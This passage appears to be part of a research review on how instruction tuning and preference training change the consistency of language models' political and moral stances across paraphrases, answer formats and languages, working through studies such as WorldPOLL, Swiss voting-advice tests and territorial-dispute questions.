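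Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more than changing the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they asked for a verdict on 1,200 of the original and rewritten posts. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a separate system message, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. When they added free-form advice to the comparison, all three ways of asking led to the same verdict in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that disagreement comes from sorting the free-form advice into five categories, since human readers agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time.

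All four models in this study are tuned, so the study cannot show whether a base model would have judged the retold stories more consistently.

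## Newer political tests of base and tuned models

Since the Stanford study, several teams have asked base models and their tuned versions political questions. The tuned models' answers varied less than the base models' in some tests and more in others. Much of the difference between tests comes from how each team counted answers that were neutral or only weakly favored a side.

### Politicians' posts from 23 countries

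Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used politicians' posts on X (formerly Twitter) instead of survey questions. They collected 108,125 posts from January 2023 to April 2026 and machine-translated the foreign-language ones into English. They dropped reposts, holiday greetings and posts with links or mentions of other accounts, and used a small language model to remove uncontroversial ones. To avoid repetition, they then grouped similar posts and took one from each group. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, has 4,600 posts, with 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each of 23 countries.

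Each model answered five multiple-choice prompts about a post. It had to identify the political position in the post and then choose a label. The prompts asked whether the model was aligned with, favoured, was compatible with, agreed with or supported that position. Every prompt also offered the opposite answer, "neutral" and "not sure". Using several prompts avoids relying on a single wording, which *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) calls insufficient for studying political bias.

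The team compared a base model with its tuned version in each of three model families. The table shows how often the answers to the five prompts agreed and how many answers were neutral. Each arrow goes from the base model's figure to the tuned model's.

| | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |
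| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

When every answer was counted, the tuned model was more consistent than its base model in Llama, much less consistent in Gemma and slightly less consistent in Qwen. The Gemma and Qwen results are in the same direction as the Stanford finding. But when Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers, agreement was higher in tuned Llama and Qwen than in their base models, and almost the same in both versions of Gemma. According to the team, this is because many of the disagreements were between taking a side and staying neutral, not between support and opposition.

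The team does not define agreement exactly, but it is probably the share of posts on which all five answers matched. Elsewhere in the study, a rule that required only four matching answers kept 73% of tuned Gemma's cases, compared with the 49.5% in the table.

### How neutral answers lower agreement

Suppose a politician's post calls for a higher minimum wage, and four invented models answer the five prompts about it.

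| Answers to the five prompts | Do all five match? | Do they match without neutral answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Support five times | Yes | Yes |
| Support four times, neutral once | No | Yes |
| Support four times, oppose once | No | No |
| Neutral five times | Yes | No answers left |

The model that was neutral once never contradicted itself, but a strict count treats it just like the model that opposed the position once.

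A few scattered neutral answers can lower agreement a great deal. If a model answered "neutral" to 10% of prompts at random and "support" to the rest, all five of its answers would be "support" on only 59% of posts (0.9⁵). At 13%, the share would fall to about 50%, which is tuned Gemma's actual figure, even though the hypothetical model never answers "oppose".

Tuned Gemma gave more neutral answers than that, 22.1%. If these had been spread at random, they alone would have lowered agreement to about 29%. Its agreement was much higher, so its neutral answers must have been concentrated on certain posts. Neutral answers lower agreement only when a model is neutral about a post under some prompts and not others.

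Leaving out the neutral answers creates a different problem, because fewer answers are more likely to all match. If a model picks its usual side 90% of the time and the opposite side 10% of the time, five answers will all match on 59% of posts, four on 66% and three on 73%. About one in five of tuned Gemma's answers were neutral, compared with about one in thirty of its base model's. The filter therefore probably helped the tuned model more, and the near-tie between the two (67.8% and 68.2%) could hide a slight loss of consistency. The same effect could account for part of the gains in Llama and Qwen. If Osman and colleagues instead dropped every post that had a neutral answer, the comparison would still favour the tuned models, because the remaining posts would be the clearer ones.

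Base models hedged too, though not always by answering "neutral". Base Llama gave no neutral answers, yet its agreement rose from 56.9% to 70.1% after the filter, presumably because the filter removed "not sure" answers. Tuning may therefore have changed how Llama hedged as well as how often.

Whether a neutral answer should count as a change depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers can ignore neutral answers if they only want to know whether a chatbot will back a policy when talking to one voter and attack it when talking to another. But they need to count neutral answers if they want to know whether it treats every voter the same, because a voter who gets a balanced summary is treated differently from one who gets an answer supporting the policy.

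### What neutrality looks like without a menu

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same Llama 3.1 8B pair 84 unfinished sentences to continue. The base model's continuations were partisan, but they didn't always favor the same party. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and it described access to abortion as a right. When a sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it continued in the foundation's voice. The tuned model produced balanced text on every political prompt. On abortion, for example, it described the topic as complex and sensitive and began listing arguments for and against.

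These sentences are about different subjects, so a change of side between them isn't a contradiction, but they show how much a multiple-choice test can leave out. Like Röttger and colleagues, Tam objects to tests that leave no room for a balanced answer, because the side a model then takes depends partly on how the question is framed.

Offering a neutral option doesn't fully solve this. The tuned Llama balanced on all of Tam's political prompts chose "neutral" for only 11.4% of its answers in WorldPOLL. Other models choose neutral options far more often. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares 24 models' stated preferences with their choices, between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences were "equal preference" or "depends". *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found in early trials with GPT-4o that models seemed more inclined to stay neutral when neutrality was an explicit option. Neutral answers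 rose after tuning in all three WorldPOLL families, but the size of the rise probably depends a good deal on which answer options are offered.

Osman and colleagues also had the tuned Gemma model write replies to the politicians' posts, and a second model labelled the stance of each reply. In the 1,460 cases where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers had agreed, the written reply took the same stance as those answers only 59.8% of the time. The prompt for the replies told the model to express a clear opinion, so mismatches were likely for posts it had marked "neutral".

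Some neutral answers were also sensible. One post promised that Labour would make Britain better off, and a model chose "neutral" because the post named no policy. Two annotators examined 30 cases in which the answer formats disagreed. They found five in which the model cited a lack of information in its multiple-choice answer and five in which it declined to take a position, neither of which is much like a change of opinion.

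### Five questions that are not quite paraphrases

The five WorldPOLL prompts differ in substance as well as wording. One asks whether a view is aligned with the model's "default political viewpoint", and another whether it is compatible with the model's "usual response tendency". A chatbot that usually gives both sides could reasonably call itself neutral on compatibility and still agree with the post. Only the compatibility prompt tells the model not to refuse because the statement is political and not to judge whether it is true. Some of the disagreement between prompts may therefore come from models correctly following different instructions.

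The order of the answer options may also have raised agreement. All five prompts list the positive answer first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would give the same answer each time, whatever the post said. One tuned model in the wider study, the Israeli DictaLM, never consistently opposed the posts of any political group. The fixed order could have raised agreement most in base models if they struggled with the instructions, which asked for a summary, a label and a reason in a strict machine-readable format. Osman and colleagues don't describe a separate prompt for base models.

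The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and agreement varied erratically with size. Tuned Gemma agreed with itself on 64.2% of posts at 4 billion parameters but only 49.9% at 12 billion. Tuned Qwen fell from 70.8% at 7 billion to 54.5% at 14 billion. These differences between sizes within a family are larger than any gap between base and tuned versions, so generalizing from one pair per family would be rash. Machine translation and missing context add more noise, since a short post about a local quarrel can be hard to interpret even in its original language.

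WorldPOLL is good evidence that small tuned models choose "neutral" more often than their base models do when it is an option. It is weaker evidence about whether tuning makes them contradict themselves more or less, though these three model families show no sign of a large increase in outright reversals.

### Predicting the answers of Swiss politicians

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) got base models to answer "yes" or "no" by putting a nearly completed questionnaire in the prompt. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters compare candidates, and 192 politicians who won seats in the 2023 parliamentary election had filled it in. Each prompt listed one politician's answers to 60 policy questions and ended with a statement of values, such as the claim that innocent people need not worry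 about state security measures. The model had to predict whether the politician agreed with the statement.

The team averaged the predicted probability of "yes" over the politicians and subtracted the share who said yes. If 30% agreed with a statement and the model's average prediction was 50%, its bias was +20 percentage points.

To see how much wording mattered, the team had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each of seven statements and calculated how widely the bias varied across them. The measure was the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. It rose from 4.6 points in the base model to 16.2 in the tuned model for Llama 3.1 8B, from 4.3 to 14.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 1.9 to 11.7 for OLMo 7B. (The formula in the paper leaves out the step of subtracting the average bias, but the reported figures only make sense with that step included.)

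This matches the Stanford claim more closely than anything in WorldPOLL. It uses paraphrases, includes a large model, and gives the base and tuned versions the same prompt, which Moore and colleagues did not do. The result doesn't depend on the politicians' real answers. When Haller and colleagues answered the 60 questions at random, the spread for Llama 70B still rose from 4.0 points in the base model to 17.4 in the tuned one.

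Much of the increase came from a few statements. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B in percentage points, again with the base model first. The bias figures are for the original wording.

| Statement | Spread across paraphrases | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The innocent need not fear state security | 3.7 → 29.2 | 8.2 → 0.0 |
| Free markets benefit everyone in the long run | 3.5 → 7.0 | 0.6 → 4.2 |
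| The state must redistribute wealth | 5.4 → 6.9 | 3.4 → 4.9 |
| A parent at home is best for a child | 3.9 → 17.1 | 21.0 → −26.5 |
| Digitalization offers more opportunities than risks | 3.9 → 28.1 | −23.5 → 0.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 4.0 → 6.7 | −2.9 → −18.8 |
| Protect the environment even if growth suffers | 5.4 → 6.2 | 4.5 → 10.8 |

On four of the seven statements, the tuned model's spread was only one to four points larger than the base model's. State security and digitalization account for more than half of the tuned model's total spread. Moore and colleagues had found that tuned Llama 3 was similarly uneven across topics.

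The row on state security also shows why testing a single wording is risky. Tuned Llama 70B had no bias on the original statement, but its bias varied by about 29 points across the paraphrases, so its perfect score was largely luck.

Some of these paraphrases may not mean quite the same thing. One says that a person who has committed no crime does not need to be anxious about security measures, which is a claim about feelings as much as danger. The team describes no human check of the paraphrases. Loose paraphrases can't explain the whole gap, because the base models received them too, but they might explain why a model that responds more strongly to the text changes its answers more.

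### The undecided base model again

Across all the statements and politicians, base Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points. Its tuned version averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 41 points, close to the 50 points that complete certainty on every answer would have produced. The base model's probabilities were usually close to an even split, so the objection to the Stanford scores applies at least as strongly here.

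Base OLMo is an even clearer case, because it answered "no" all 1,222 times, regardless of the statement or politician. Its spread of 1.9 points is the lowest in the comparison, but it would be odd to call this a steady political outlook.

Tuned models were also better at the task. Tuned Llama 70B predicted the politicians' answers correctly 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 54.5% for its base model. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61.6% of the time. One drawback of the base model's stability was that it often ignored information that should have changed its prediction.

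These predictions of other people's answers don't show what a model would say if a user asked for its own view. They are still inconsistent, because the politician and the 60 earlier answers stay the same when the last statement is paraphrased, so the prediction should too.

### Where tuning reversed the bias

The clearest reversal was on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time. Both base Llama models overestimated how many politicians agreed, by 17.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 21.0 at 70 billion, while the tuned versions underestimated it by 28.9 and 26.5 points.

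Tuning appears to have moved the models from having almost no preference to predicting "no" for nearly everyone, rather than replaced a conservative opinion with a liberal one. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement. Adding the bias to that share gives an average prediction of roughly 48% for the smaller base model and 51% for the larger one, both close to an even split. The tuned models predicted about 1% and 3%.

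Two other reversals are less convincing. On the free market, the bias of Llama 8B went from +6.9 to −6.9 points, but each figure has a standard error of 3.6, so neither is clearly different from zero. On digitalization, Llama 70B went from −23.5 to +0.9, so tuning removed the bias more than it reversed it. On the same statement, tuning increased the bias of Llama 8B from −26.8 to −73.1, so its effect on a given topic evidently isn't consistent even between two sizes of one model.

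### A test in which base models look less steady

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about consistency. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as a base model and at three later points in its training, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement came in six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning. The researchers combined each version with 12 different instructions and drew 30 answers to each of the resulting 72 prompts, or 2,160 answers per statement.

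Ceron and colleagues combined the answers into a score for each of eight policy areas, from −1 for steady opposition to 1 for steady support. A score near 0 meant that the model switched between support and opposition. The base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions but more weakly, and in two areas its leanings were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ceron and colleagues describe base models as giving less consistent answers than tuned ones, and they attribute the weak leanings to base models' inability to follow instructions.

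The conflict with the Swiss study arises partly because the two studies define consistency differently. Suppose an undecided model gives support a probability of 55% under every wording, while a firm model gives it 95% under nine wordings out of ten and 5% under the tenth. In the Swiss study, the undecided model would have a spread of 0 and the firm model a spread of 27 points, so the undecided model would look far more consistent. On Ceron and colleagues' scale, the undecided model would score 0.10 and the firm model 0.72, so the firm model would look far more consistent.

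Lack of commitment therefore makes base models look better in one study and worse in the other, though both teams could be describing the same behaviour. Ceron and colleagues' design does have an advantage, however, because it includes reversed statements. A model that always answers "no", as the older OLMo did on the Swiss questionnaire, would take both sides of the same issue and no longer look consistent.

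### Stability of beliefs about plain facts

If tuned models vary more on some political questions, tuning might make their answers less consistent in general. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide a contrast using questions with right answers in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They compared 12 tuned models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, with their base versions on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

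For this comparison, they used a small classifier, called a probe, instead of asking the models questions. They trained it to recognize from a model's internal activity whether the model was processing a true statement, a false one or one about something invented. If the probe classified a statement as true, they counted that statement as one of the model's beliefs, even if it wasn't true.

They then tested whether each belief survived alongside other statements. For a belief P and another statement x that the model did not reject, they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P". An example would be "Given the city of Surat is located in India, the city of Oslo is located in Norway." A second probe estimated how strongly the model still treated P as true. The stability of P is a simple share:

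stability of P = number of statements x that leave P above the threshold / number of statements x tested

The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the model believes. A belief that stays above it with 440 of 500 other statements has a stability of 0.88, which is about the typical average for tuned models on city locations. Two beliefs can look equally strong alone but differ in how well they hold up. For example, a model might give equal support to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also rate it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

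Dies and colleagues compared base and tuned models using only statements that both versions of a model believed. Across 12 pairs of models and three subjects, the tuned model had the higher average stability in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely, and the team describes the result as a tendency, not a uniform effect.

This test keeps the wording of P fixed and changes only the statement before it, which usually has nothing to do with P, so it is not a paraphrase test. It also measures internal activity, while paraphrase tests use the model's answers. A model could score well here and still answer a reworded question differently. The political studies measured something else, so these results can't show that tuning makes models more stable on facts and less stable on opinions. They do count against the broader idea that tuning makes everything a model has learned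 less stable.

The link between this measure and a model's actual answers is also weaker for base models. Dies and colleagues challenged the models' true-or-false judgements three times in a row, comparing beliefs that were equally strong but differed in stability. In the tuned models, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 cases, although the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. In the base models, the differences clustered around zero, perhaps because base models aren't trained to hold a conversation.

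## Answers that change with the language of the question

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) that GPT-4 named Russia as the owner of Crimea when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Both replies added that the international community does not recognize Russia's 2014 annexation, so they had much the same content apart from the country they named. A test that records only the chosen country counts them as a complete reversal.

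Rewording or reversing a question in English can't reveal whether a model's answer changes with the language. Moore and colleagues asked their American questions in four languages and found the answers fairly consistent, but they did not compare base and tuned models in that test. Most later research on other languages doesn't make the comparison either, because it covers only tuned models.

### Why a translated question can get a different answer

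A model learns each language from different writers. Turkish text about the disputed islands in the Aegean probably favors Türkiye's claims more often, and Greek text favors Greece's, so a model asked in Turkish may draw mostly on Türkiye's arguments. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o gave different answers in different languages when asked who owns the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The model answered Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but China in Chinese. When the researchers added English documents about the dispute to the prompt, the answers in Chinese also changed to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral. A tendency to favour the country associated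 with the language would explain only some of these results. The Philippines and Malaysia also claim some of the islands, but the model did not favour either country when asked in Tagalog or Malay.

Fine-tuning may also affect how much a model's answers vary between languages, because most fine-tuning examples are in English. If what the model learns from them carries over fully to other languages, tuning should make its answers more alike across languages. If it carries over only in part, the model might give the balanced reply it learned in tuning when asked in English, but a reply closer to its base model's when asked in Amharic.

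The translation can also be wrong. Alali and colleagues print the English, Ukrainian and Russian versions of a question about which side is justified in the war that began in 2022. The Ukrainian version has the same meaning as the English, but the Russian one means roughly "which side came forward in the conflict". The error had no visible effect here, since none of the models that answered translated questions changed its stance on the war.

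Even an accurate translation can favour a side, because some places have no neutral name. Spanish speakers usually call the Falkland Islands the Malvinas, which is Argentina's name for them. Iran and its Arab neighbours disagree about whether to call the water between them the Persian Gulf or the Arabian Gulf, so a translator has to favour one side in the wording of the question.

### Telling a change of language from a change of wording

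A model that gives one answer in English and another in German may be responding to the wording of the question rather than the language. Suppose it supports euthanasia under 80% of possible English wordings and 80% of German ones. Two English wordings picked at random will get opposite answers 32% of the time, and so will an English wording and a German one. A researcher who tested one wording per language would find contradictions on about a third of such questions and might attribute them all to the change of language.

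Now suppose support falls to 20% in German. Two wordings in the same language still disagree 32% of the time, but an English and a German wording disagree 68% of the time. Only the extra 36 percentage points can be due to the switch of language. A study therefore needs several paraphrases in every language. It also needs to measure how much answers vary when the same question is simply repeated. *GYROval* (2026) did this for eleven models on a test of cultural values, and found that scores barely changed between repeated runs but clearly changed when the same items were translated.

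Either the model or the translator could still have caused the excess. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch limited the translator's influence by having it translate the template "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" once for each language, then filling in place names translated separately. The word for "territory" therefore stayed the same across disputes within each language, and the translation program had no information about which countries were disputing which place. This method produced some bad grammar in languages where names change their endings.

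Another check is whether the result holds with a different translator. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) did this for English and Chinese in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They gave models disputes from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum and dilemmas from a Chinese collection, each in both languages. They also told the models which language to reason in, so a model might read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese. Nine models completed all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

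Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit stories, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The ratio was about the same on the Chinese dilemmas. It was slightly larger when Google Translate translated the stories instead of language models, so one translator's mistakes don't explain the result.

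These are net changes, and counting individual flipped verdicts gives a different result. On the Reddit stories, switching the language of the story flipped about as many verdicts as switching the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the language of the story flipped more verdicts in four of the nine models. The net changes and the individual flips are compatible if reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while translating a story flips verdicts in both directions and the flips largely cancel out. Close cases and small differences in translation would produce flips that cancel out in this way.

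When the team told models to reason in Chinese, it also told them they were native Chinese speakers, so some of the leniency may come from playing a character. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when the team asked models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards. The models' Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and verdicts tended to be more lenient when the reasoning was shorter.

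### Seven disputes in two languages

Alali and colleagues asked nine tuned models about 24 political issues, most of them from Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked about each issue in three English wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried to change that stance by adding an argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, or translating it into the local language. For some disputes between countries with different languages, they translated the question into both languages.

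In these two-language disputes, the models' stances reversed between the languages in 36.7% of cases. The team does not report the count behind this percentage, but other figures in the paper make it fairly certain that it was 18 of 49. There were seven such disputes, and seven models could answer the translated prompts (Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could not), which gives 49 pairs of a model and an issue. The total of 525 translated answers also fits seven models answering three prompts on each of eleven other issues and six prompts on each of these seven. The percentage covers only issues on which two countries are openly at odds, so it does not measure how often the models' stances reverse on political issues in general.

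The Aegean dispute is the clearest example. The English question was "Which side is justified in the 'Aegean islands' dispute between Turkey and Greece?" GPT-4o mini chose Greece under all three English wordings. It still chose Greece, by majority, even when the prompt included Türkiye's argument, when it included both countries' arguments and when the question was reversed. It also chose Greece when asked in Greek, but it chose Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

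Other models behaved differently on the same dispute. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini supported Greece under every method, including in Turkish. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek each changed stance under exactly one of the four methods, though the published counts don't show which method.

Kashmir is a much weaker case. Eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to the question's three English wordings, so a further change in Hindi or Urdu is little evidence that language matters. Chance also affects the results, because the team sampled answers randomly and drew only one per wording. A model whose answers favoured Greece 80% of the time in both languages would still produce opposite majorities in about 19% of such comparisons.

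Alali and colleagues conclude that translating the question was the most effective way to change a model's stance. Among the seven models that could answer in other languages, translation changed the stance 30 times, compared with 27 for an opposing argument and 15 for a reversed question. These counts understate translation's lead in one respect, because the researchers translated only 18 of the 24 issues. But for issues translated into two languages, they counted a change if either language gave a new stance, so translation had two chances to succeed where the other methods had one.

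Other influences are sometimes stronger than the language of the question. Even in English, DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it. None of the four OpenAI models changed its answer on Crimea under any method, so GPT-4's successors may no longer show the reversal that it showed in 2023.

### Political training in English that moved five languages

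Answers about the disputes suggest that a model can hold a different position in each language. But Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found little difference between models' positions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used the 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues also put to OLMo 3, and collected 516,240 answers from each model in each language.

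The researchers tested consistency within each language before comparing languages. A model had to keep its stance when the wording of the statement, the instructions or the order of the answers changed, and switch sides when the statement was negated or reversed. Only six of the 15 models passed at least half of these tests on average, and the researchers compared languages for just those six. Across all statements, answers in the other four languages did not lean significantly further left or right than answers in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which got more support in German, Spanish and Italian.

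The models that Weeber and colleagues call "unaligned" are instruct and chat models that had not yet received the team's own political training. The team left out base models because they did not follow the required answer format. When tuned models give matching answers in five languages, the match could come from learning to predict text or from the developers' tuning, much of which was in English. With base models, it could come only from learning to predict text.

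Matching answers could also be a coincidence, with separate opinions in each language that happen to agree. To test this, the team trained two of the models further, the 3-billion-parameter Phi 3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using only English, and checked whether their answers in other languages changed. The training used direct preference optimization on statements from the election manifestos of parties in English-speaking countries. In the left-wing version of the training data, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and in the right-wing version these preferences were reversed.

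Answers in all five languages shifted together. The shift to the right was larger, because both models had started on the left. After the training, the only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's answers about the welfare state. Training in English evidently also changes answers in other Western languages, at least in these two small models, which counts against the idea that it affects only a model's English answers. The experiment does not show what the developers' original tuning had done, because it began after that tuning was complete.

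An average over a policy area can also hide reversals on single questions, because a German answer that moves left on one question cancels one that moves right on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers in German, French, Italian and Romansh on each of 48 Swiss popular votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%.

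A high score is less impressive when a model gives mostly the same answer, because its answers will often match across languages by chance. Grok gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes, but it said yes to only 6% to 17% of them, depending on the language. A model that answered at random at those rates would match in all four languages on about 61% of votes. At GPT-5.4's rates, which are close to an even split, it would match on only about 13%. Mistral, which scored low, said yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh figure comes from about 28 answers.

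The results on Swiss votes and on territorial disputes need not conflict. German and French speakers in Switzerland argue about roughly the same policies, and each side of a pension reform has supporters in both languages. Greek and Turkish writers, by contrast, largely take opposite sides on the Aegean. A model whose answers are mostly consistent across languages could still change its answer on a question where the training text in each language favors a different side.

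### Beyond Western languages

Weeber and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of training text, and they thought languages with less of it were unlikely to differ from English. Other studies give this little support. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average political scores from −2.5 in Portuguese to +1.2 in Northern Sotho, where zero is neutral. Amharic also had a clearly positive score, while English had a negative one. But each average is based on 62 statements and has a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so many of the differences between languages could be noise. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages and found no simple divide between those with more training text and those with less. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the models' political positions about as much as French or German did.

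Missing answers make it harder to compare a model's stances across languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), no model had more than 1.8% unusable answers in English, but every model had a high rate of them in Persian. If a model skips certain questions in one language and answers them in another, its average can differ between the two languages even if its stances don't.

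*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that models change their answers to reflect what speakers of each language tend to think, which might have made the changes a good thing. The study compared the moral judgements of 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish with people's judgements, and found that the models' judgements differed substantially between languages. Yet the models generally matched people best in English, even when the people's judgements came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language, and switching to Chinese changed the models' judgements without bringing them closer to Chinese ones.

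### Base and tuned models across languages

Few studies have yet tested whether tuning makes answers more or less consistent across languages. The best direct evidence on contested questions comes from a 2023 study of territorial disputes by Li, Haider and Callison-Burch. They compiled a list of 251 disputed territories and asked models about each one in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, 49 languages in all. The models included four base models and the versions that other researchers had trained to follow instructions, such as BLOOMZ, made from BLOOM, and mT0, made from mT5.

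The table gives the results in percent, with the base model first. Consistency is the share of language pairs in which the model named the same country. The contested disputes are the 90 territories that no single country controls. The last column shows how many percentage points more often a model named the country in control when asked in that country's language than when asked in a rival's.

| | Consistency, all disputes | Consistency, contested disputes | Pull of the language |
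|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 50.7 → 53.5 | 56.3 → 50.5 | 36 → 31 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 53.9 → 59.3 | 49.9 → 47.1 | 35 → 18 |
| mT5 580M | 64.1 → 57.8 | 57.2 → 53.2 | 15 → 4 |
| mT5 13B | 62.6 → 61.8 | 52.0 → 60.1 | 1 → 4 |

Across all disputes, fine-tuning made the BLOOM models more consistent and the mT5 models less consistent. On contested disputes, three of the four models became less consistent. Fine-tuning also weakened the tendency to favour the country whose language the question was written in. This happened in three of the four models, most of all in the larger BLOOM model, where the tendency fell by half. Consistency did not rise correspondingly, because a model can stop favouring that country and still answer differently in different languages.

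Random guessing would produce a consistency of 43.5%, so none of these models had much of a settled view. The measure uses only the country to which a model gave the highest probability, so unlike the Stanford score, it makes undecided base models look inconsistent. Because the measure is biased against base models, it is somewhat surprising that tuning didn't help more on the contested disputes. But the tuned models are early ones that learned from example instructions without preference optimization, so the result may not hold for current assistants.

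An older line of research, often cited on this subject, uses a different kind of fine-tuning. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) further trained small mT5 models on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, including passages from the Bible and the Quran. The models were trained only to fill gaps in text, not to follow instructions, so by the usual definition they remained base models. The researchers then had them complete 237 statements from the World Values Survey in 13 languages, for example by choosing whether interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

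Training on as few as 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the text and the languages. Training in one language pushed the answers in all the test languages in a similar direction and made them more alike, which fits the later finding that political training in English shifts the answers in several languages together. Training in four languages at once kept the answers more distinct and closer to the real pattern of differences between countries.

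It is less clear whether the models acquired any values from the training text. Choenni and colleagues traced the changed answers to the training sentences that had influenced them most. When different training languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of those sentences were translations of each other. The team suggested from this that the meaning of the text might not be the main cause. Small models with weak preferences may change many answers after almost any further training.

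Two recent studies examined whether tuning changes how models handle different languages internally. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) estimated which language a model's internal activity most resembles. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to shift it towards English, but found little systematic shift. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, tuning left the overlap between languages mostly unchanged. Findings about grammar may not apply to opinions on topics like Kashmir, but these results don't support the idea that tuning generally makes a model's internal handling of different languages more or less similar.

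Newer political comparisons of base and tuned models don't test whether answers change with the language of the question. Osman and colleagues gave the models all the politicians' posts in English so that language would not affect the results. A stronger test would give current pairs of base and tuned models several paraphrases of each question in each language, include non-Western languages, and have people check the translations.

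Developers can also directly train models to be consistent across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make tuned models' English and Chinese answers to knowledge questions more consistent. Consistency rose from 68.9% to 72.3% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70.9% to 71.8% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains are modest even though the questions have right answers. The researchers also warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase differences that belong to a language or culture, a risk that would be greater for questions about values.

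## Which stage of training changes the answers

A chat model has usually been through SFT and then preference optimization, and either could have made its answers less consistent. Most of the comparisons so far treat the two as a single step. Moore and colleagues could not tell which stage was responsible because Meta and 01.AI had not published their tuning data. Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning base models themselves on public data, or by studying models whose developers release a copy after every stage.

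### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models separately on two public datasets. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The first dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The second, Alpaca, contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

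The team tracked the models' stances with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The questions were adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

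Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's average neutral share on immigration by .38. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training, or roughly 500 of 6,000 steps. The team saved its first copy of the model around then, so the change may have come even sooner. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (+.01) but raised support for immigration by .15.

Each model seems to have picked up the stance of its training examples. In WildChat, 72.3% of the conversations that resembled the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% of such conversations supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

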